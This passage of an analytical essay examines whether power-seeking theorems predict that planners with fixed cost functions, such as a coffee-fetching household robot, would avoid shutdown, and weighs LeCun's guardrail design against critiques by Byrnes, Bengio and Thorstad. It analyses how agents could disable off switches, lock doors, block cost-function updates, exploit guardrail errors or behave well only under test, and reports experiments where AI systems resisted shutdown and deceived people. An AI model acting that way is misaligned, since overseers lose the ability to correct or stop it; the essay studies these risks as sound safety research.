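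Their agent's utility also depends only on the final state, so the act of taking resources carries no penalty. If a planner's cost function includes even a tiny cost for each action, the tie in Theorem 1 disappears, and the planner leaves the region alone. Theorem 2 is harder to avoid this way, because the cost of acting would have to exceed what the agent gains from the resources.

The regions must also be independent, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge is not entirely realistic. Lemma 1 assumes that what the agent does in one region affects the others only through the pool of resources. If the owner notices that the batteries are missing and switches the robot off, taking them harms the robot's plan for the kitchen.

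The argument also assumes that the agent knows how everything works and always finds the best sequence of actions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say this makes the agent more or less omniscient, and that their model is unsuited to showing when a limited algorithm would start behaving this way. A planner that considers a few dozen candidate plans might never consider one that involves the garage.

Finally, the agent in the model has no deadline. This matters in the main example, the Bit Universe, where each region is a row of m bits that can be 0, 1 or burned. At each step, in each region, the agent can burn one bit to gain a unit of energy and spend a unit to flip another bit. It wants as many ones as possible in the regions it cares about. If it is indifferent to one region, and the others contain at least m zeros, every optimal plan burns all the bits in that region or all but one. Caring about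 the region doesn't preserve it either, because the agent then sets nearly all of the region's bits to 1 or burns them.

The proof for the indifferent case starts with a plan that leaves two bits unburned and improves it, in some cases by adding actions at the end. A planner that has already used all H steps can't add any. It can also burn at most H bits of any one region in a single plan.

Thorstad (2024) makes a different objection in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. He thinks the result mainly concerns how an agent trades off the things it values, which is a familiar problem, and adds little to the case for instrumental convergence. Theorem 3 supports this reading, since an agent that cares enough about a region will leave it alone. But this doesn't reassure us about a planner whose cost function covers very little. For example, if the cost is the distance between the predicted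 image and an image of the goal, the planner is indifferent to anything that doesn't change the predicted image.

### Finite trees of choices

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney thinks regions and rules for allocating resources are too specific to support a general claim about instrumental convergence. Tarsney's agent instead faces a finite tree of choices and chance events. Each path ends in one of at least three outcomes, and the agent maximizes expected utility over them. A planner with a finite number of possible actions, a horizon of H and only a terminal cost faces a tree like this.

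Each strategy produces a probability distribution over outcomes. In the simplest of Tarsney's definitions, an agent has more power in position A than in position B if every distribution available from B is also available from A, along with at least one more.

Tarsney assumes that we know nothing about the agent's goal and represents the goal with a random utility function. The *symmetry* assumption makes every permutation of a utility function equally likely. Every range of utility functions has positive probability, but the probability that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero. Under these assumptions, an agent choosing between two positions is more likely to choose the one with more power.

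The result applies to survival with a little idealization. If someone destroys the agent, only one probability distribution remains possible. An agent that survives could get the same distribution by doing nothing, and it usually has other options.

Suppose an agent that stays on can bring about any one of n outcomes, including the one shutdown would lead to. If it values no two of them equally and chooses at random when its options tie, it stays on with probability 1 − 1/(2n). That is 75% when n is 2 and 95% when n is 10. If the horizon is too short for the agent to affect the outcome, n is 1 and the probability is 50%.

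Tarsney also proves a stronger result that applies to a single known goal. Suppose three outcomes would be equally likely after shutdown, but by staying on, the agent can shift a little probability from any of them to any other. Staying on is then strictly better for every possible goal except one that values all three outcomes equally. The agent would even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to stay on.

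This argument is the most direct way to apply Tarsney's framework to a planner with one fixed cost. It doesn't depend on symmetry, because it holds for every goal individually. But it requires that the agent can shift the probabilities in every direction. That condition fails if "robot off" is itself an outcome with its own cost and shutdown makes that outcome certain.

Tarsney's proof that power can't rank all options uses two positions. With ten outcomes, the agent in the first position can rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second position, it can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others.

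| Goal | Expected utility in the first position | Expected utility in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid one bad outcome (worth 0, the others 1) | 1 | 11/12 |
| Achieve one good outcome (worth 1, the others 0) | 1/9 | 1/4 |

Tarsney's assumptions allow nearly all the probability to go to goals close to the first kind, or nearly all of it to goals close to the second, so they don't determine which position a random agent is more likely to choose. This is less of a problem for a planner with a known cost. A cost that only penalizes collisions resembles the first goal, while a cost for missing a single target resembles the second.

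Tarsney thinks the results become more predictive when agents have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents that maximize expected utility would find this attractive, unless their prospects were already very good or seeking power meant giving up a lot. In a world where even the most powerful actors fall far short of this, the results may predict little. A finite-horizon planner must also be able to gain such power within its horizon, so a path that takes months isn't an option in a ten-second plan.

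Having more power in this sense doesn't always leave others with less. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any toppings another suggested, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza.

### The cost of a possible override

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, returns to the off switch and derives an incentive from the goal's need for continued operation, without any distribution over goals. Let X* be how much of its goal the agent can expect to achieve if nobody ever interferes. Let v be the probability that someone overrides it and L the average loss if they do. The agent can then expect to achieve

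$$X^{*}-vL$$

If L is positive and nothing else changes, this falls as v rises, so the agent is better off when people are less likely to override it. Clark calls the claim nearly analytic and says most of its content is in the conditions.

One condition is that achieving the goal doesn't require people to exist and do well. Another is that the agent needs to keep operating for some length of time T with its goal unchanged. The agent must also hold its goal as *settled*, meaning that it doesn't expect an override to teach it anything about its goal or to prevent its own mistakes.

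A planner with a fixed cost function meets part of this last condition because it has no uncertainty about that function. Its world model determines whether it expects people to correct its mistakes. If the model predicts that the owner will stop the robot before it drops a tray of cups, the override lowers the predicted cost, so the planner has a reason to leave the switch alone.

A task that fits inside H steps can still satisfy the condition on T, as the coffee errand does with a horizon of seven. Some tasks of the same length don't satisfy it, such as running the dishwasher, because once the robot has started the machine, switching the robot off doesn't affect whether the cups get clean. Clark excludes goals that no longer depend on the agent once it has started some process.

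Clark also says that an agent whose planning horizon is shorter than T never takes the override into account. This is true if the cost changes only when the whole task is finished, but not if partial progress counts. For example, when the robot carries the six cups one by one, its plan for H = 4 has a total cost of 14. If someone switches the robot off after the first step and the remaining cups still count toward the cost, the total is 20. The planner therefore has a reason to avoid shutdown even though it can't finish the six-step task within its horizon.

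The size of the incentive depends partly on the length of the plan. Suppose the owner switches the robot off about once a day, at random times, and this always ruins the task. The chance of an override, v, is about 0.01% during a ten-second plan and 28% during an eight-hour one. Blocking the switch can't recover more than vL, where L is the loss from an override, so it isn't worthwhile if it costs more than that. Clark cites related theorems by Elliott Thornley in which more patient agents accept higher costs to influence whether someone presses a shutdown button. But the incentive can be large even over ten seconds if the model predicts that the owner is about to press the switch, because v can then be close to 1.

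Clark gave eight frontier language models the premises and asked what followed, to test whether they could derive the argument. In a pilot, five concluded that the agent had a reason to make an override less likely or less damaging. The other three didn't, because the prompt had described the override as outside the agent's control. After Clark corrected the wording, 60 of 79 answers reached the conclusion. The experiment doesn't show what any of these models would do if someone tried to shut it down. But the three dissenting answers illustrate a limit on the argument. If the planner can't affect the switch, the risk of an override raises its expected cost without giving it any reason to tamper.

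## The case that a fixed cost with guardrails avoids the problem

The cost function of Russell's coffee robot depends only on whether the coffee arrives. LeCun replies that no competent designer would build such a machine. A sensible cost function would also include terms that penalize forbidden actions, so a plan to disable the off switch would score badly even if it delivered the coffee.

### LeCun's design

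LeCun described his design in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. A cost module computes a number for the agent's "discomfort" in each state the world model predicts. The module has two parts. The *intrinsic cost* is hard-wired, so neither training nor outside interference can change it. The *critic* is a trained network that estimates future intrinsic cost, much like a learned terminal cost.

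LeCun suggests many possible terms for the intrinsic cost, in passages that the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes quotes in *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. The cost might be low when a robot is standing up, has a full battery, meets a new situation or sees joy in people nearby, and high when it is close to a fire or holding a dangerous tool.

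LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of lecture slides, divides the costs into two kinds. A task cost C measures how far the final predicted state is from the goal. Guardrail costs $G_i$ are fixed terms meant to ensure safety, and they apply to every predicted state. The planner solves

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \;\; C(s_H)+\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_i G_i(s_t)$$

LeCun describes this as identical to model predictive control. Checking every state matters because a plan can be harmful even if its final state is good. For example, a robot tidying a kitchen might swing a knife past someone's face. The final state would be perfect, but a guardrail on the intermediate states would penalize the plan.

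The design allows long plans. According to the paper, the agent's ultimate goal is to minimize intrinsic cost over the long run. The slides also describe planning at several levels, using a trip from New York University to Paris as an example. The top level plans in large steps, such as getting to the airport, and each step becomes a goal for the level below. Guardrails apply at every level. A machine that can plan that far ahead has time to interfere with an off switch, so the design's safety depends mainly on its guardrails.

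### Tasks that end

LeCun answered Russell in a 2019 Facebook discussion, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He first argued that a robot sent to fetch coffee no longer has a reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee, so people can turn it off then.

This is true of the coffee robot described earlier, but with a horizon of seven the robot still disables the switch at the start of the errand. Other tasks, such as keeping a table clear, never end because there will always be more cups to move.

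In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler argued more broadly that highly capable AI can take the form of services, systems that do particular tasks with bounded resources and time. He argued that such systems need not act as general agents with long-range goals. For the household robot, a bounded task might be to clear this table by eight o'clock using no more than two batteries.

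Limits like these weaken some of the incentives. If the robot in the garage example may use only two batteries, it gains nothing by taking more. The argument is weaker for shutdown, since fetching coffee is already a bounded task. A deadline limits how long the robot has a reason to protect itself, but the robot may still have that reason until the deadline.

Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Russell also treat the length of plans as important in *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024). They focus on *long-term planning agents*, systems designed to prefer the plans they expect to serve a goal best over a long time horizon. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind would have an incentive to escape human control. Testing might not reveal the danger, because the agent could recognize a test and behave well until it was over. They propose that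 governments prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind.

A robot that plans ten seconds ahead is not in this class, but LeCun's full design, which aims to minimize cost over the long run, may be.

### Safeguards in the objective

LeCun's main argument in 2019 was that designers would include safeguard terms in the objective and a way to add more when unexpected problems appeared. He compared Russell's robot to a car without brakes, which would be deadly but which nobody would build. He added that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, and that a second machine built only to stop it would win if it had similar computing resources.

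He also claimed that instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives than hard-wired objectives, and cited orangutans, which do not try to dominate one another. But a planner weights a subgoal by exactly how much it reduces the cost. With a horizon of ten, disabling the switch reduces the coffee robot's expected cost from 6.46 to 5.50. A one-time penalty would prevent this only if it exceeded 0.96.

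Yann LeCun made a stronger claim in an interview with TIME, saying that a system with hard-wired objectives "by construction, cannot produce an output that does not abide by the guardrails." Whether this is true depends on what happens when a guardrail conflicts with the task.

### Penalties and prohibitions

A guardrail can be a penalty, which adds to the cost of a plan, or a prohibition, which removes the plan from consideration. A large enough gain can outweigh a penalty.

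Suppose the household robot again chooses between carrying cups by hand and fetching the tray, which holds all of them, but now with a horizon of ten steps. To reach the tray, it must spend one step within arm's length of a toddler. The designer gives that step a penalty of 5. The total costs are:

| Cups on the table | Carry by hand | Fetch the tray, no guardrail | Fetch the tray, penalty of 5 | Fetch the tray, prohibition |
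|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 12 | 17 | Not allowed |
| 10 | 45 | 20 | 25 | Not allowed |

The penalty keeps the robot away from the toddler when there are six cups, but with ten, the tray saves so much time that the robot accepts the penalty. The prohibition works for any number of cups. A larger penalty would also work here, but to set it, the designer would have to know the most time that breaking the rule could ever save.

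LeCun's descriptions of guardrails fit both penalties and constraints. The planner in his slides minimizes the task and guardrail costs together, which makes the guardrails penalties. His statement to TIME describes a prohibition. AMI Labs describes planning actions "subject to safety guardrails", and mathematicians usually use "subject to" to introduce a constraint.

An infinite penalty would amount to a prohibition. But as Meta AI explained, the 2022 design assumes that every module is differentiable, so the planner can improve a plan by following the slope of the plan's cost. A sudden jump to infinity has no slope to follow, so designers may be tempted to use a steep but finite penalty instead.

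Prohibitions can also rule out every available plan, since a toddler who walks up to the robot may leave it with only plans that begin with a forbidden state. The robot then needs a fallback, and stopping may not be safe if it is carrying boiling water.

Absolute prohibitions are even harder to apply when outcomes are uncertain. Almost any movement near people has some probability of hurting someone, so a rule that allowed no risk would prevent the robot from doing almost anything near them. A designer can instead limit the probability of harm in each plan. Suppose the limit is 0.1% and the robot carries out 2,880 ten-second plans in a row over eight hours. If each plan used its full allowance and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one harmful event would be about 94%.

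Another option is a budget for expected harm. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that such a budget limits only the average harm across possible futures. A plan with a 0.1% chance of a harm scored at 500 has an expected harm of 0.5, so it would satisfy a budget of 1. LeCun's slides also allow planning for the worst case, which would reject this plan if the world model's possible outcomes included the harm.

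### What the world model has to predict

With a penalty, the world model has to predict how much harm a plan would do and how much the plan would help with the task. An error in either prediction can make a harmful plan look worthwhile. With a prohibition, the model only has to predict whether the plan would break the rule, but if it misses a violation, the rule won't block the plan.

*Towards Safe World Models* distinguishes prediction errors from missing rules. If a robot has a guardrail against scalding people but wrongly predicts that a pot of hot tea is lukewarm, a better world model would help. If nobody included scalding in the guardrails, the robot could predict the burn perfectly and still pour the tea. A plan can therefore meet the planner's internal safety condition even when the rules are incomplete or the predictions are wrong. The paper also cites work in which systems that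 learned under safety constraints still violated them during learning and exploration.

Rare errors matter more when a planner searches through many plans. Suppose 1,000 candidate plans break a rule, and the model has an independent 0.1% chance of failing to detect each violation. The chance that it misses at least one is 63%. If breaking the rule also saves a lot of time, the planner will probably choose a plan whose violation was missed.

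LeCun acknowledges part of this problem in his slides, which list planning with inaccurate world models and preventing bad plans where the model is uncertain as unsolved problems. He also argues that acting without a world model is worse. In Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he says that almost no current AI agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, and that this might be dangerous. A guardrail on future states needs predictions, which is a good reason to have a world model, but this does not show that the model will be accurate enough.

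Some evidence suggests that predictive guardrails help. *SafePred* (2026) tested one that uses language models to predict the consequences of actions taken by AI agents that operate computers. The guardrail improved the agents' safety, and the paper found that predictive guardrails recognized long-term risks better than guardrails that only react. Its analysis of failures found that the predictive guardrails were limited by the quality of their reasoning and of the safety policy people had written for them.

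### Writing a rule for every route

An agent can often achieve the same harmful result in several ways. In the 2019 debate, Zador objected that killing people would rarely be the coffee robot's best plan, because the robot could protect its off switch in countless other ways, such as with an impenetrable force field. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one outcome he wants to prevent.

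Zador's point also suggests why a narrow guardrail may fail. Suppose a rule forbids the robot from touching its off switch, but locking the kitchen door takes one step and protects the switch equally well. Locking the door has the same expected cost as disabling the switch, so the robot has just as much reason to do it. The designer could forbid that too, but the robot might instead hide or send the owner on an errand.

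A broader rule could forbid any plan that makes it harder for people to switch the robot off. This would cover all these routes, but the world model would have to predict what people would notice and what they could do about it. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that an outer system with a veto over a neural network makes a safety argument possible, but it raises a related difficulty, which is that many of the remaining objections depend on human society as well as the physical world.

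LeCun told TIME that designing guardrails is not as hard as people think, because it is somewhat like designing laws. Bengio makes the same comparison but draws the opposite conclusion. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Addressing the existential risks of AI*, he argues that nobody can formally state everything that makes behavior unacceptable, just as nobody can write laws without loopholes, which people with enough to gain work hard to find.

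LeCun replies that designers can correct their mistakes. In the 2019 debate, he accepted that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed objective, and concluded that objectives must be updatable. He said Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks when the side effects became clear. Russell thought this example supported his view, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that already reached billions of people.

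LeCun also compares AI to jet airliners, which took decades of careful engineering to become very safe. TIME added a note that thousands of passengers died in the process. The comparison is reassuring only if early failures are survivable and people can still make corrections afterward.

In 2019, LeCun said that people could modify a machine's objective directly and that part of it should be trainable. It is also unclear how this fits with the 2022 paper, which makes the intrinsic cost immune to learning and outside modification to prevent a drift toward bad behavior. The critic and the *configurator*, a module that adjusts the system for each task, could still change what the agent does, but they would not correct a mistake in the intrinsic cost.

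If people can replace the cost function, the planner may choose a plan that stops them, because it compares plans using its current costs. Suppose a robot's owner is about to add a rule against carrying glass cups. The robot's current cost function counts every cup left on the table, including the glass ones, so a plan that prevents the update could have a lower total cost. A guardrail would also have to rule out such plans.

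### Byrnes's objection to the intrinsic cost

Byrnes argues that some of the terms LeCun suggests would themselves encourage an agent to escape control. He discusses three of them:

- Hunger, meaning a cost for low battery charge. If people might not recharge the agent, it has a reason to manipulate them into doing so or to secure its own power supply.
- Pain, such as a cost for physical damage. If people might damage the agent or fail to protect it, the agent has a reason to gain control over them.
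- Curiosity, a lower cost for new experiences. If people might not provide enough novelty, the agent has a reason to find it without permission.

This problem is more serious the further ahead the agent plans. A robot whose battery lasts eight hours gains almost nothing from securing a power supply during a ten-second plan. But Byrnes is criticizing a design meant to minimize discomfort over the long run, where running out of power does matter.

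Byrnes considers the reply that designers could leave these terms out. He thinks curiosity may be essential for the system to work at all, and that useful goals such as designing a better solar cell create similar incentives.

LeCun expects future systems to have something like curiosity. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that when a system is uncertain what an action will do, it should try the action and correct its model if the prediction was wrong. This is a reasonable way to learn, but it sends the agent into situations where the predictions its guardrails depend on are least reliable.

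The paper also suggests social terms, such as a lower cost when people are happy or praise the agent. In one implementation Byrnes imagines, people would rate video frames for human joy, praise, company, interaction and pain, and a neural network trained on the ratings would become a fixed part of the intrinsic cost. An agent could score extremely well by strapping people to beds and drugging them so that they constantly thanked it. Byrnes does not claim this would necessarily happen, but he sees no strong reason to expect it wouldn't.

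He identifies two places where such a system could go wrong. The fixed network could incorrectly evaluate a situation unlike any in its training data, and the critic could predict the wrong future cost for an unfamiliar plan. Because the agent searches for low-cost plans, it would tend to find these errors.

Byrnes's version of the network is a guess. The paper says that the intrinsic cost receives a representation of the world's state, which need not be raw video. A different input would change which situations fool the network, but not the pressure to find them. It could also add a difficulty, because the representations may change if the perception system keeps learning, while the cost that takes them as input stays fixed.

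In his slides, LeCun lists learning the cost module as another unsolved problem. One approach he mentions is to give low costs to behavior the system has observed. If that behavior came mostly from everyday life, it would include few examples of the strange plans that worry Byrnes.

Byrnes also anticipates the defense that a vision paper leaves every component vague. He replies that anyone proposing to create a new intelligent species would need to work out how to make it care about people before going any further. LeCun had taken the opposite view in 2019. He said such arguments are like debating "the sex of angels" until someone has the beginnings of a design for an intelligent autonomous system.

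### Bengio's objection to goals

In the same debate, Bengio worried that a future AI system might be intelligent enough to defeat people's attempts to give it safe objectives. LeCun replied that people could build equally powerful systems to set those objectives. He compared these systems to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, where one neural network produces examples, such as images, and a second, the discriminator, judges whether they look real.

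Bengio answered that such judges tend to be biased. If a generator trains against a discriminator that never changes, it usually learns to produce a narrow range of high-scoring examples. A planner searching for low costs under a fixed guardrail similarly tends to exploit the guardrail's mistakes, even if the planner is not learning.

Aktagon's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports that Bengio has since proposed "Scientist AI", which would understand and predict the world without having goals or intentions of its own. He described laboratory experiments in which advanced AI systems tried to resist shutdown and deceived people to achieve their objectives, and he argued that telling AI systems to be helpful and harmless is not enough.

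LeCun agrees that safety should not depend on training a system to behave well after it is built, and in his slides he calls for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". His design includes a world model, which is close to Bengio's predictor because it only predicts what would follow from an action. The cost module sets the goal, and the actor searches for plans that achieve it. Bengio's proposal amounts to keeping the predictor and leaving out the cost module and the actor.

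One difficulty is that people want AI systems that do things. Bengio acknowledged this in an interview with Robert Wiblin and said he could have explained his position better. He suggested that in the short term, a predictor without goals could improve the guardrails that companies already place around agents they do not trust.

Used this way, Bengio's predictor would check an agent's plans much as LeCun's guardrails do, and like them it would need accurate predictions and a good definition of harm. The main difference is that LeCun's planner uses the guardrail costs to construct its plans, while an agent doesn't have to see a separate monitor's scores. Hiding the scores makes the monitor's mistakes harder to exploit, although an agent that can keep submitting plans until one passes may still find them.

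## The case that theorems about most goals say little about one goal

LeCun and his critics disagree about how a machine with a particular cost function would behave. The power-seeking theorems are instead about how many goals would lead a machine to behave in a certain way. Applying such a count to one planner requires a reason to think its cost function is like most others.

### One function and its orbit

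The theorems hold for the orbit of any reward function, but they describe the orbit as a whole, and that particular function may be an exception.

Thorstad gives an example in Turner and colleagues' eight-state environment. An agent values Off at 3, L1 and L2 at 2 each, R1 and R2 at 1 each, and the start and entry states at 0. It shuts itself down at once, however patient it is, because no other state is worth as much as Off. There are 1,680 versions of this reward function in its orbit. For an agent that maximizes average reward, they divide like this:

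| What the agent does | Versions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids Off | 1,210 | 72% |
| Shuts down | 321 | 19% |
| Either, because they tie | 149 | 9% |

The versions that avoid shutdown outnumber those that favor it by nearly 4 to 1, which satisfies Turner and Tadepalli's bound of 3 to 1. But Thorstad's agent has one of the 321, and the other versions don't affect its behavior, because an agent maximizes its own values, not rearranged versions of them. Thorstad calls this the "motivational inertness" of permutations.

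If someone had drawn the reward function at random from this orbit, 72% would be a sensible estimate of the chance that the agent avoids shutdown. But anyone who can read the function can work out whether the agent avoids shutdown without relying on that estimate.

### When the set contains one goal

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem requires the permuted goals to stay in the set under consideration. Suppose that set contains only the planner's actual cost function, c.

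If c favors shutdown, the theorem requires a permutation that turns c into a goal that favors staying on. Any such goal is outside the set, which contains only c, so the theorem doesn't apply. If c favors staying on, the conditions hold trivially because there is nothing to permute, and the theorem implies only that 1 is at least n times 0. We would have to know what c favors to reach even that conclusion.

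A planner with a replaceable cost function is easy to retarget, so the theorem supports a prediction about a large collection of such planners whose owners picked their cost functions at random from an orbit. But a designer who can replace the cost function can also choose one of the exceptions on purpose.

Theorems about a single agent need information about what that agent prefers. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley about an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, press it, or stop others from pressing it. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent doesn't care about the act of tampering itself. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably stop others from pressing it.

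Thorstad replies that a request to shut down can change what an agent prefers. A dog may want to eat something disgusting and still drop it when told to. An artificial agent could take the request as evidence that continuing would be harmful, or care about respecting people's requests. A planner with a fixed cost function would respond this way only if the request changed the costs that its world model predicts, or if the cost function included a term for ignoring requests.

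### Dreamland

To show how much the count depends on the way a modeler divides the world into states, Thorstad also replaces Off in the eight-state environment with *Dreamland*, a large network of states that the agent can never leave. Inside Dreamland, the agent can stay in any state or move to any other in one step. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do on the left or on the right. Turner and colleagues' theorem then implies that, for most reward functions and at every discount rate, entering Dreamland is optimal at least as often as going left or right.

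Suppose the rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution. In the original environment, the 3-to-1 bound means an average-reward agent shuts down at most 25% of the time. With 36 dream states in place of Off, the agent enters Dreamland at least 90% of the time.

Thorstad draws a dilemma from this. If agents would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy remedy for shutdown avoidance. But Thorstad sympathizes with the response that perhaps a sophisticated agent would notice that the dream states are all much alike and value them accordingly. In that case, the number of states doesn't predict what the agent will do, and it no longer matters that Off is a single state.

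The number of states doesn't matter for a planner that counts cups, because the same cups are left on the table in all 36 off states.

### Could the goal easily have been different?

Permutations might still be relevant if they were goals the agent could easily have had. Thorstad considers this the most natural reading. It implies that an agent that accepts shutdown does so by luck, because slightly different training would probably have given it values that favor staying on.

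Thorstad tests this on a human example. Suppose a person values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. There are 24 ways to assign these values to the four acts, and 18 of them make a crime the best option. Nobody would conclude that the person had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal, because upbringing and experience don't assign values at random. Adding more crimes to the list would raise the 75% figure without making the person more likely to commit one.

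The argument is strong when a learning process has shaped the goal to fit its subject. It is weaker when designers make mistakes, because a mistaken cost function, such as one that leaves out a single guardrail, may be close to the intended one and still favor a very different plan. But predicting the effect of such a mistake requires knowing which mistakes designers tend to make, and an orbit doesn't contain that information.

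Thorstad also objects to *premise shifting*. Warnings of catastrophe depend on agents that would go as far as disempowering humanity, and resistance to shutdown enters the argument only later, as a reply to people who propose switching such agents off. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would also gather resources at others' expense, but Thorstad finds little support for this in the theorems. Even an agent whose goal is to save the whales can seek a better position from which to achieve it. This objection leaves open the narrower question of whether a planner would avoid shutdown.

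### What random goals would predict

Even if goals are random, the predictions may be modest. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random. The value she assigns to each possible outcome is drawn independently from a symmetric distribution, and these distributions all have the same mean.

In any choice between two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either. With three or more acts, some can be more likely choices than others, but given that she can also care about which act she performs, each of n acts still has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25% for three acts.

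Gallow finds three biases, some of which require somewhat stronger assumptions. Sia tends to favor acts that leave less to chance. In one illustration with three acts, she chooses the most predictable act 38% of the time and the least predictable 29%. In many simple cases she also tends to keep her present desires, and she tends to favor choices that lead to more choices later.

The last bias is the closest to Turner and colleagues' results. Suppose Sia can take a different prize each day for ten days, and the game ends when she takes one. If she plans ahead and her values for the prizes all come from the same distribution, she takes the first only if she prefers it to the other nine, so she waits with probability 90%.

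But a tendency to keep choosing does not always favor survival. In another of Gallow's games, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If she survives the roulette, she faces the same choice again. All else equal, she is more likely to play than to take the safe option.

Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to say either. This is a good point about an agent with thousands of possible projects, but it is less reassuring about an off switch, where the agent often has only two options. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney says that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. However, Tarsney doesn't argue that the goals of real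 AI agents will resemble random ones.

The two philosophers also model shutdown differently. Tarsney treats being off as equivalent to staying on and doing nothing, while Gallow's Sia may care about the difference. A planner's cost function determines which description fits. If the cost is the number of cups on the table, being off and idling have the same cost when there are six cups on the table either way. If the cost function also has a term for being off, the two costs can differ, and the planner may prefer either state.

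### Turner's reassessment

Turner has also become critical of the theorems, now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment, and regrets spending thousands of hours on proofs about power-seeking.

One reason is that a reward in modern reinforcement learning strengthens or weakens the behavior that preceded it, so the resulting network need not aim at reward. This reason applies only weakly to a planner that compares plans by an explicit cost. Turner still thinks the later theorems are informative about decision-makers that choose by results, such as how many diamonds a decision leads to, and a planner chooses this way.

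Turner's other reason applies more widely. Counting the functions that fit some training data is a poor way to predict which of them a network will learn. For example, nearly all the functions that correctly answer a set of 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers fail on almost all of the other 100 million or so, yet networks trained on such a set do learn to add. This example doesn't show that a learned goal will be a good one.

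### The reply that part of the goal may be random

The best reply is that we may not know a system's goal as well as we think. If training leaves part of the goal undetermined, that part could be close to a random draw. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) turns this idea into a theorem.

They assume that an agent learns a reward function, which may differ from the one its designers used. The *training-compatible goals* are the reward functions for which the agent's behavior in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, designers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. Its behavior was compatible with both a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

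Suppose the agent encounters a state it never saw in training, where one action leads to shutdown and the others lead to more unfamiliar states. Krakovna and Kramar reason that the rewards of these states had no effect during training, so permuting them turns one compatible goal into another. The permuted goals therefore stay in the set, a condition that fails for a single known cost.

This step does not hold for every goal if the agent could have reached the unfamiliar states during training. A goal that rewarded those states highly would have made going there optimal. Since the agent never went, that goal would not be compatible with its behavior.

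The proof uses *recurrent* states, those to which the agent can keep returning. For each one, it counts the expected visits, giving later visits less weight:

$$V_{s,\gamma}=\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbf 1(s_t=s)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1(s_t=s)$ is 1 if the agent is in state s at step t and 0 otherwise. If the agent can reach s in one step and stay there, the count is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9. If s is ten steps away, the count exceeds 1 only when γ is above about 0.82.

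Let $r_{\text{off}}$ be the reward of shutdown, which the agent receives only once, and let $r_s$ be the reward of s. All rewards are zero or positive. If shutdown is optimal, then $r_{\text{off}}$ is at least $V r_s$. When V is greater than 1, $r_{\text{off}}$ is therefore greater than $r_s$, ties aside. Swapping the two rewards makes going to s worth at least $V r_{\text{off}}$ and shutting down worth only $r_s$, so the agent stays on.

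Each recurrent state with a count above 1 provides a separate swap. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, again leaving ties aside. Nine such states make this fraction at least 90%. To treat this fraction as a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a compatible goal uniformly at random.

### The same proof with a finite horizon

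For a planner that adds up H steps without discounting, the visit count becomes the expected number of visits within the plan:

$$V_{s,H}=\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbf 1(s_t=s)\right]$$

The proof still works for the plan the agent chooses. Suppose a robot is on a large, unfamiliar floor divided into squares. At each step it can wait or drive to one of the four neighboring squares. If its movements are certain, a count above 1 means it can spend at least two steps of the plan in a given square.

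| Horizon H | Squares with a count above 1 | Guaranteed share that avoids shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | None |
| 2 | 5 | 5/6, or 83% |
| 5 | 41 | 41/42, or 98% |
| 10 | 181 | 181/182, or 99% |

Even the exception at H = 1 arises because two states can have the same reward. If none do, one visit is enough for the swap to work, and the five squares available at H = 1 also guarantee 5/6.

The high percentages depend on counting the shutdown reward only once. If the planner counts it on every remaining step, as in Turner and colleagues' model, the swap is certain to work only for squares where the robot can spend as many steps as it would spend switched off. These five squares are its own and the four neighboring ones, so the guaranteed share is 5/6 at every horizon.

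The proof also requires nonnegative rewards, which correspond to costs of zero or below. A cup count or a squared distance is a cost of zero or above, so each state on the way to s can make the plan worse, and the proof no longer works.

Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and ask for research that relaxes them. Some fit a planner better than others:

| Assumption | Planner with a hand-written cost | Planner with a learned cost |
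|---|---|---|
| The agent learns a goal in training | No, the designer supplies it | Yes, in the cost network |
| Training picks the goal at random from the compatible set | No | Doubtful |
| States and actions are finite in number | Approximately | Approximately |
| Rewards are nonnegative | Usually not | Depends on the network's output |
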